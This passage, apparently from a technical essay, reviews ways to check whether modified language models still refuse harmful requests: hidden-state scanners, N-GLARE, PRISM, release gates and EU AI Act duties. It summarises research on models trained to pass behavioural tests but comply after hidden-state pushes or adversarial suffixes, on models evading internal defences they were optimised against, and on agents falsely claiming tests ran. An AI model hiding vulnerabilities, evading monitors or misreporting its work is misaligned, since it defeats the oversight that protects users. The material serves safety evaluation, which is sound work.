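The scanner gives the base version of Llama-3.1-8B a score of 0.69, which also corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69. Messenger's explanation is that a model without safety training never learns to represent harmful and benign content in different regions. But Lee and colleagues trained probes on the same base model and got AUROCs of 0.915 to 0.944.

The two results are closer than they look, because an AUROC above 0.9 doesn't require a very large separation. Under the earlier formula, the figures from Lee and colleagues correspond to separations of about 1.9 to 2.2 for the base model and 2.4 to 2.7 for the chat model. On their prompts, the scanner's thresholds would put the base model near the critical line and give the chat model a warning, even though it is an ordinary model. A threshold of 3.5 makes sense only for the 16 pairs it came from. It is still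 unclear why the base model's separation on those pairs is so much lower than the chat model's, 0.69 against 5.67.

**Prompt matching.** The two prompts in a scanner pair often share most of their words, and the harmful ones cover subjects as different as explosives, poisoning and bank fraud, so few words recur often enough to help separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by word counts. On the prompts that Lee and colleagues used, the word-count baseline described earlier is equivalent to a separation of about 1.4, so part of the base model's good result may come from vocabulary. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that probes rely heavily on trigger words and phrasing.

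**Trained probes.** The scanner uses the line between the class means, however noisy that line is, while a trained probe can learn to ignore noisy directions. Suppose the class means differ by 1 along each of two independent directions. The standard deviation is 5 along the first, which mostly reflects the topic, and 0.5 along the second. The line between the means runs diagonally between the two, so it picks up most of the topic noise and gives a separation of

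$$D=\frac{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}{\sqrt{(5^2+0.5^2)/2}}\approx 0.40.$$

A probe that uses only the second direction scores $1/0.5=2$. The corresponding AUROCs, computed from the same hidden states, are 0.61 and 0.92. If base models have more of this unrelated noise along the line, they could recognise harm fairly well and still get a very low score.

Lee and colleagues used 400 prompts, while the scanner uses 32 per concept. Small samples tend to inflate the separation, so the scanner's smaller sample can't easily explain its low score, but it does make the score very uncertain. The interval for the base Llama runs from 0.76 to 2.70, which oddly doesn't include the score of 0.69. The upper end corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.97, so the two studies may not disagree.

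Base models also don't always score low. A table in Messenger's appendix includes two base models that were not among the 14. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.75, compared with 4.95 for its chat version, but the base version of Gemma 2 9B scored 5.29, higher than the 4.66 of its chat version. The prompts and method were the same as for Llama, so they can't explain the difference. The base Gemma comfortably passes all three concepts without any refusal training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scanner detects safety training.

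### Two other methods that avoid generating text

N-GLARE and PRISM also evaluate a model from its hidden states. N-GLARE is meant to rank models by safety, while PRISM ranks modified copies of a model by how much their predictions may have worsened. In the table, red-teaming means testing a model with deliberate attacks.

| | AMS | N-GLARE | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 96 short prompts | Benign and jailbreak conversations | Questions with correct answers |
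| Needs a reference model | Only for the second test | No | Yes |
| Output | Separation of harmful and benign prompts | Separation of paths through hidden-state space | Upper limit on the change in prediction loss |
| Reported cost | 10 to 40 seconds | Under 1% of the tokens and time of red-teaming | 8.9 seconds for 256 maths problems, against 556.7 to generate answers |
| Compared with | 20 harmful requests per model, 14 models | 21 kinds of test, about 40 models | Loss on five benchmarks, two main model families |

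*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tracks a model's hidden states through a conversation. It uses four kinds of input: ordinary conversations ($B$), recorded jailbreaks ($J$), the same jailbreaks with a standard refusal in place of the assistant's replies ($R$), and the underlying harmful request stated plainly ($P$). It records the last token's hidden state just before each reply and averages it over the lower, middle and upper layers.

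From the ordinary conversations, they find the main directions in which hidden states normally vary. Let $r(h)$ be the part of a hidden state that lies outside those directions. The turning angle between one reply and the next is

$$\theta_t=\arccos\frac{(h_{t+1}-h_t)^{\top}r(h_t)}{\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert\,\lVert r(h_t)\rVert}.$$

An angle near 0 degrees means that the hidden state is moving directly away from ordinary conversation, and an angle near 180 degrees means that it is moving back. Lin and colleagues divide each conversation into stages $s$. At each stage, they compare the angles for two kinds of input using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The total over all stages is the separability, or JSS, and the model's final score is

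$$S=\frac12\cdot\frac{\mathrm{JSS}(J,B)}{\mathrm{JSS}(P,B)}+\frac12\cdot\frac{\min_s \mathrm{JSS}_s(J,R)}{\max_s \mathrm{JSS}_s(J,R)}.$$

The first ratio is high if a jailbreak moves the hidden states about as distinctively as a plain harmful request does. The second is high if the jailbreak stays equally distinct from a refusal at every stage. Both ratios can be high even when the separation is small. For example, a model whose hidden states barely change in response to any harmful request could score high because the change is equally small for all of them.

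Lin and colleagues report that the scores rank models in much the same order as red-teaming, with near-perfect agreement in small groups of models and slightly less in larger ones. Their appendix suggests the agreement is weaker. It lists what appear to be the two ratios alongside an overall red-teaming score for each model. Averaging the ratios for 35 of these models gives a rank correlation with the red-teaming score of only about 0.12. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, has the lowest average but the third-highest red-teaming score. This check isn't conclusive, because the column labels don't quite match the formulas in the text, but the numbers are hard to reconcile with strong agreement across the whole pool.

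The choice of conversations also affects the ranking. When Lin and colleagues switched between four jailbreak datasets, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with one another. Their estimate also understates the compute N-GLARE needs, because it counts a whole pass through a conversation as a single token and leaves out the work of producing the jailbreaks. N-GLARE would probably still need much less compute than red-teaming, in which one model writes attacks, another answers and a third judges.

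The evidence from a single model during training is more encouraging. As Lin and colleagues trained a model to be safer, the separability of jailbreaks and refusals changed before the refusal rate did in 74% of runs, by a median of 4.4 training steps. It did not consistently change before the rate of unsafe answers.

**PRISM.** Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, compare a modified model with its reference model at the very end of the network, where the scanner doesn't look. Both models read the same questions and correct answers. The method then compares their final hidden states and the matrices that turn those states into scores for the next token. If $\mathcal R_0$ and $\mathcal R_1$ are the average prediction losses of the reference model and the build, then

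$$|\mathcal R_0-\mathcal R_1|\le K\sqrt{(\rho_0-\rho_1)^2+2\rho_0\rho_1(1-\Omega)}+\gamma .$$

Here $\rho$ is the typical length of a hidden state, and $\Omega$ is 1 if the two sets of hidden states are the same apart from their overall size. The formula uses them to separate a change of scale from a change of shape. $K$ is the largest distance between the output vectors of any two tokens, and $\gamma$ measures the difference between the output matrices. In a Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.1-8B tested on MMLU, $\rho$ went from 138.95 to 140.35 and $\Omega$ was 0.9765. The scale term under the root is about 2 and the shape term about 917, so quantization mainly changed the shape of the hidden states.

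The bound for that build was 98.06, but its loss had changed by only 0.0356. The bound is therefore useless as an estimate, but it ranks builds fairly well. Its average rank correlation with the real change in loss was 0.875 for quantized models and 0.831 for LoRA checkpoints. CKA did about as well on the quantized models, at 0.899. As Lin and Sun point out, the same pass through the model also gives the real loss, so the bound isn't needed for ranking when there are plenty of test questions. It has an advantage when there are very few. With eight sequences per benchmark, a version of the bound reached 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the directly measured loss.

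None of the five benchmarks tests refusal. Lin and Sun present PRISM as a way to decide which builds to evaluate next, not as a safety test or a substitute for evaluation. A researcher could apply it to harmful prompts followed by written refusals, but an average over tokens would be a poor guide to whether the model still refuses. Suppose a refusal is 50 tokens long and the probability of its first token falls from 95% to 20%, while the other 49 are as likely as before. The model would usually start its reply some other way, but the average loss would rise by only $\ln(0.95/0.20)/50\approx 0.031$, less than the Q4_K_M build's change on MMLU.

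## What a passing scan does not show, and which tests should accompany it

A release gate is a check that a modified model must pass before deployment. A gate that relied only on Google's scanner would have passed DarkIdol, which complied with nearly every harmful request, so a gate must also test the model's replies. A model that refuses properly also needs an internal test, though this is less obvious.

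### Models that refuse until someone pushes them

The best argument for examining a model's internals comes from Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*. They trained a copy of each of three small chat models to refuse harmful requests in ordinary use but comply after a small, fixed change to its hidden states in one middle layer. They call these copies "dissociated" models. The "audit gap" is the difference between the safety that passive tests can certify and the vulnerability that appears when someone intervenes on the model.

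The first two rows of the table are ordinary tests of replies, and the rest are interventions.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Dissociated copy | Llama 3.2 3B | Dissociated copy | Qwen2.5-3B | Dissociated copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests answered | 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 13.3% | 5.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts answered | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Complied after an optimised push | 3% | 54% | 9% | 86% | 48% | 82% |
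| Complied after a push in the harmful direction | 0% | 96% | 8% | 83% | 17% | 88% |
| Harmful training updates needed for 80% compliance | 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The optimised push is a change to the middle layer's hidden states, found by search, that makes the model likely to begin with an agreeable phrase. Its size is limited to 6% of the hidden states' typical length. Random pushes of the same size produced compliance on at most 12% of prompts, so the push's direction matters, not just its size.

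The Latent Vulnerability Score measures how much safety a model loses relative to the size of the push. If $H$ is a harmlessness score from a separate model, $y$ the normal reply and $y'$ the reply after a push $\delta$, then

$$\mathrm{LVS}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;H(y)-H(y')\big)}{\ln(1+\lVert\delta\rVert)+0.0001}.$$

The same 1.5 drop in harmlessness gives a score of 0.63 for a push of length 10 and 0.33 for a push of length 100. An openly harmful model also scores close to zero, because its harmlessness can hardly drop further, so a low score is reassuring only if the model also refuses harmful requests.

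The optimised push is better evidence than the push in the harmful direction, because the copies' training had used the harmful direction, while the optimised push used a direction found by search. Jiang and colleagues also attacked the Llama pair with text alone, by searching for a suffix to add to each prompt. The attack worked on 52% of 25 requests for the dissociated copy and 16% for the original, so at least one copy is more vulnerable even to someone who can't change its hidden states.

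Passive tests may be able to find these models. The jailbreak test had only 15 prompts, and the Llama copy answered five while the original answered none. Jiang and colleagues treat this as sampling variation ($p=0.0625$). At the same rates over 30 prompts, the $p$-value would have been about 0.002 and the jailbreak test would have detected the copy.

Jiang and colleagues' passive internal test was also easy to pass. A frozen probe read the hidden states of written replies and distinguished refusals from compliant answers, with an AUROC of almost exactly 1 on every model. The wording of a reply is nearly enough to tell the two apart. The probe didn't measure harm separation, which concerns requests. At the last token of the prompt, where most scans are done, the copies' middle layers had moved close to those of an openly harmful model. They note that finding the direction of this movement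 requires a harmful model for comparison. But measuring how far a copy has drifted from its original doesn't require one, and that might have been enough to raise an alarm. Their conclusion that an audit must intervene on the model is therefore stronger than their evidence supports, although the interventions did work.

Intervention results also need to be compared with those of a reference model. The dissociated Qwen has a Latent Vulnerability Score of 0.22, the same as the ordinary Gemma and slightly below the ordinary Llama, so no single cutoff on that score would separate altered models from normal ones. The optimised push does separate them, but only narrowly, with 48% compliance for the ordinary Qwen and 54% for the dissociated Gemma.

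Someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers gains little from a dissociated copy, since the ordinary models also began giving them within 25 updates. The hidden weakness would matter more if routine changes could trigger it by accident. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether they can, or whether the weakness survives quantization. There is also little sign of it in released models. When they ran the interventions on four ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5-7B responded more to the harmful direction than to a random one. It complied with 16 of 60 prompts under the harmful direction and 8 under the random one.

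### Compressed models that add steps to a procedure

In *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, Kennedy and Kennedy (2026) study the opposite failure, in which the internal check passes but the behaviour is wrong. They compressed three models and applied three checks that a developer might use to accept a build. The first was perplexity, which had to stay within 1.15 times the original model's. The second was MMLU, and the third fed random numbers into each layer and used CKA to compare the outputs before and after compression.

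Some builds used pruning and others used low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones and so discards its weakest directions. Each model then received two invented operating procedures and had to list the steps of one. Each procedure had ten ordered steps and an eleventh that depended on a condition. The score is the number of listed steps that don't belong to the requested procedure.

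| Model | Compression | Perplexity relative to original | Extra wrong steps per list | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Low-rank | 1.069 | +1.73 | 1.08 to 2.42 |
| Mistral-7B | Pruning | 1.176 | −0.15 | −0.38 to 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | Low-rank | 1.17 | +0.21 | 0.04 to 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, light | 1.089 | +0.06 | 0.00 to 0.17 |
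| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, heavier | 1.290 | +1.29 | 0.74 to 1.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning | 1.289 | +0.07 | 0.02 to 0.13 |

The Mistral build predicted text almost as well as the original but added nearly two wrong steps to each list. It is the only clear case of a build that passes the perplexity check and fails the task. Kennedy and Kennedy count the Qwen build as another, but its figure of 1.17 is above their own limit of 1.15. The light Llama build is not a clear case either, because it made hardly any extra errors.

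"Invented" is also an inaccurate label, because the count covers only steps that appear somewhere in the full set of test procedures. It therefore includes steps copied from the second procedure in the prompt and leaves out any that the model made up. Mixing up two documents is a hazard when a model acts as an agent and carries out tasks, but here the models only wrote lists.

Kennedy and Kennedy think low-rank compression does more damage because its errors are concentrated in a few directions, while pruning errors are scattered. They propose flagging a build if more than 0.7% of the squared error lies in each matrix's eight strongest directions and the total squared error is above 1% of the squared size of the weights. This rule classified all six builds they tried it on, but they had chosen the limits using those six. The share in the eight strongest directions was 0.79 to 0.90% in the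 low-rank builds and 0.54 to 0.60% in the pruned ones, so more than 99% of the error lay outside them in every build. Heavy quantization also caused some wrong steps. The advice to test agent behaviour separately doesn't depend on this explanation.

### When the test becomes the target

One compressed Qwen build scored well on a fidelity test but still added 0.64 wrong steps per list. Kennedy and Kennedy had used their fidelity measure to decide how heavily to compress each part of that build, so its good score was partly a product of the method. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

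Retrying until a build passes can get a dangerous one through the scan, even without any training or intent to cheat. Suppose a scan catches 80% of dangerous builds, and a developer whose build fails changes the settings slightly and tries again. If every build is dangerous and each has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.8^5=67\%$ after five attempts and 89% after ten. The developer may honestly believe that the last change fixed the problem.

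Training against a measurement is worse, because training favours any change that improves the score, including changes unrelated to safety. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which models evaded the internal defences they had been optimised against. Q-realign carries a milder version of this risk. It pushes harmful prompts across the original model's boundary, so a frozen probe with the same boundary would give the repaired build a good score almost automatically. A developer who uses a probe in training or to choose between builds needs different prompts, and preferably a different kind of test, for the release decision. Anyone who runs the scanner also has its 96 prompts, so a private set would be harder to tune against.

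### Deception and agent conduct

A scan for harmful requests measures how a model represents what a user asks for. It can miss deception that follows a harmless question, such as a coding assistant saying it ran the tests when it didn't. The hidden state at the end of that question should look benign because the question is benign. The operating procedures above also contain nothing for a harmfulness direction to detect.

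In agent work, much of the risk also arises after the opening prompt, when the model reads a web page or decides which file to delete. The scanner's "injection resistance" score is its closest measure of this risk, but an agent could represent malicious instructions differently from ordinary requests and still obey them when they appear on a web page. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which simple probes identified models with deliberately planted backdoors, so internal tests for hidden behaviour are possible. But these tests need probes trained for that purpose, and an agent still needs to be tested on the kind of task it will do.

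### A release procedure

Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for modified models, but the evidence supports these steps, in this order.

1. **Identify the exact build and its reference.** Record a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file) for the weights and any adapter, along with the chat template, the server software and the precision of the attention cache. Those settings can change refusals even if the weights stay the same. A student distilled from a pretrained base model has no safe reference, so its developer has to test it as a new model.
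2. **Scan the build.** Fix the layers, token position and thresholds on the reference model beforehand. Use both a frozen probe and a newly calculated direction, since each can miss changes that the other detects.
3. **Run the same harmful and benign prompts on both models.** Include jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound alarming. Keep the software, reply length and judge the same, and count changes in both directions.
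4. **Compare the result with a change that should not matter.** For a 4-bit build, this can be an 8-bit build, which in Kaya's tests changed up to 10% of labels but barely moved the overall rates. Fine-tuned and merged builds have no equally good control, though running the reference model again with the prompts in different batches at least gives a minimum for the noise.
5. **Release, escalate or reject.** Reject a build if its harmful answers clearly rise by more than the control's. Escalate if the scan and the replies disagree, or if the change is too small to interpret.

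Escalation means running more jailbreak prompts, having a person read the replies whose labels changed, and applying interventions like those of Jiang and colleagues to both the build and its reference. Agent trials should be run with or without escalation, because neither the scan nor the paired prompts would show that the trials were needed.

For example, suppose that on 500 harmful prompts, a build answers 25 that its reference refused and refuses 10 that its reference answered, so its rate of harmful answers is 3 percentage points higher. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This is a good reason to escalate if the control changed 14 labels in each direction, but a weaker one if the control's rate also shifted by 2 or 3 points.

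### How many dangerous builds get through

Imagine that 10 of 100 builds are dangerous, and that the scan catches 8 of them but also flags 9 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Of all the builds, 10% are dangerous, compared with 2.4% of those that pass the scan (2 of 83), so the scan is useful for deciding what to test first. But a developer who tested only the 17 flagged builds would release both dangerous builds that the scan missed. About half of the flagged builds are safe, so rejecting all of them without further tests would be wasteful.

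If only 1% of builds were dangerous, the same scan would flag about 107 of every 1,000 builds, and only 8 of those would be dangerous. If the 80% detection rate came from testing ten dangerous builds, it would also be uncertain, since catching 8 of 10 is compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%.

A second test helps most when it catches builds that the scan misses. A short test of replies would easily catch another model like DarkIdol, whatever the scan result. The dissociated models could pass both tests, so multiplying the two miss rates would understate the combined miss rate.

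Testing replies has a limit too, even if the build makes no mistakes. With 300 independent prompts and a true failure rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01,$$

so a perfect result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or 100 harmful answers to 10,000 harmful requests. The prompts also have to be independent. If they were ten rewordings each of 30 requests, and the model treated all rewordings of a request alike, the limit would be close to 10%. Neither figure applies to attackers, who look for prompts unlike those in the test.

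### What companies and regulators require

Microsoft already tests models that customers fine-tune on Azure, its cloud service. Its documentation describes an automatic check of the training data, which stops the job if it finds too much harmful content. After training, a second check looks for harmful responses before the customer can deploy the model. Microsoft announced the same two checks for GPT-4 fine-tuning. The second check matters more for benign fine-tuning, because the training data contains almost nothing for a content filter to find. People who download open weights and fine-tune them outside the service can skip both checks.

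A downloaded model could come with its test results. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signed claims about how someone made a model and which checks it passed, tied by a hash to the exact files. Before an organisation used the model, a gate would verify the claims and then allow, quarantine or block it. The proposal has no experimental results yet and mainly addresses tampering and malicious code. However, one type of claim is a summary of evaluations, which could include a scan and the paired refusal rates. A 4-bit copy would have a different hash, so the gate would detect any attempt to reuse the original's claims for it.

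A signature proves who made a claim and which files it covers, but not that the claim is true. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that nobody can reproduce a trained model bit for bit, so a matching hash can't confirm that the stated training produced it. It also finds that current attestation systems can't represent the lineage of a model with several parents, such as a merge. That makes even the first step of the procedure difficult for some builds.

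In the European Union, most people who modify a model have no duty under the rules for general-purpose models to repeat its safety tests. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The indicative criterion is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

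Compute is a very poor guide to lost refusals. For a model of a given size, compute grows roughly with the amount of text processed, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the Commission's limit after about 5 trillion more. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, five passes over 100 harmless examples were enough to make a model comply with most harmful requests. At 200 tokens per example, that is 100,000 tokens, or one fifty-millionth of the limit. Quantization and basic merging involve no training. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

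A modifier that crosses the limit wouldn't necessarily have to run a refusal test either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the ordinary duties concern documentation, copyright and a training data summary, and for a modifier they apply only to the modification. Model evaluation and adversarial testing are duties for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that builds a product on a modified model may have separate duties under the Act's rules for AI systems. The guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

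For modifications below the limit, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure compliance, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Orrick takes this silence to imply that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes that someone else made. A later FAQ from the Commission's AI Office also covers modified models, and CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that responsibility may depend on the degree of modification and on who controls the resulting system.

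These questions now have practical consequences because, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
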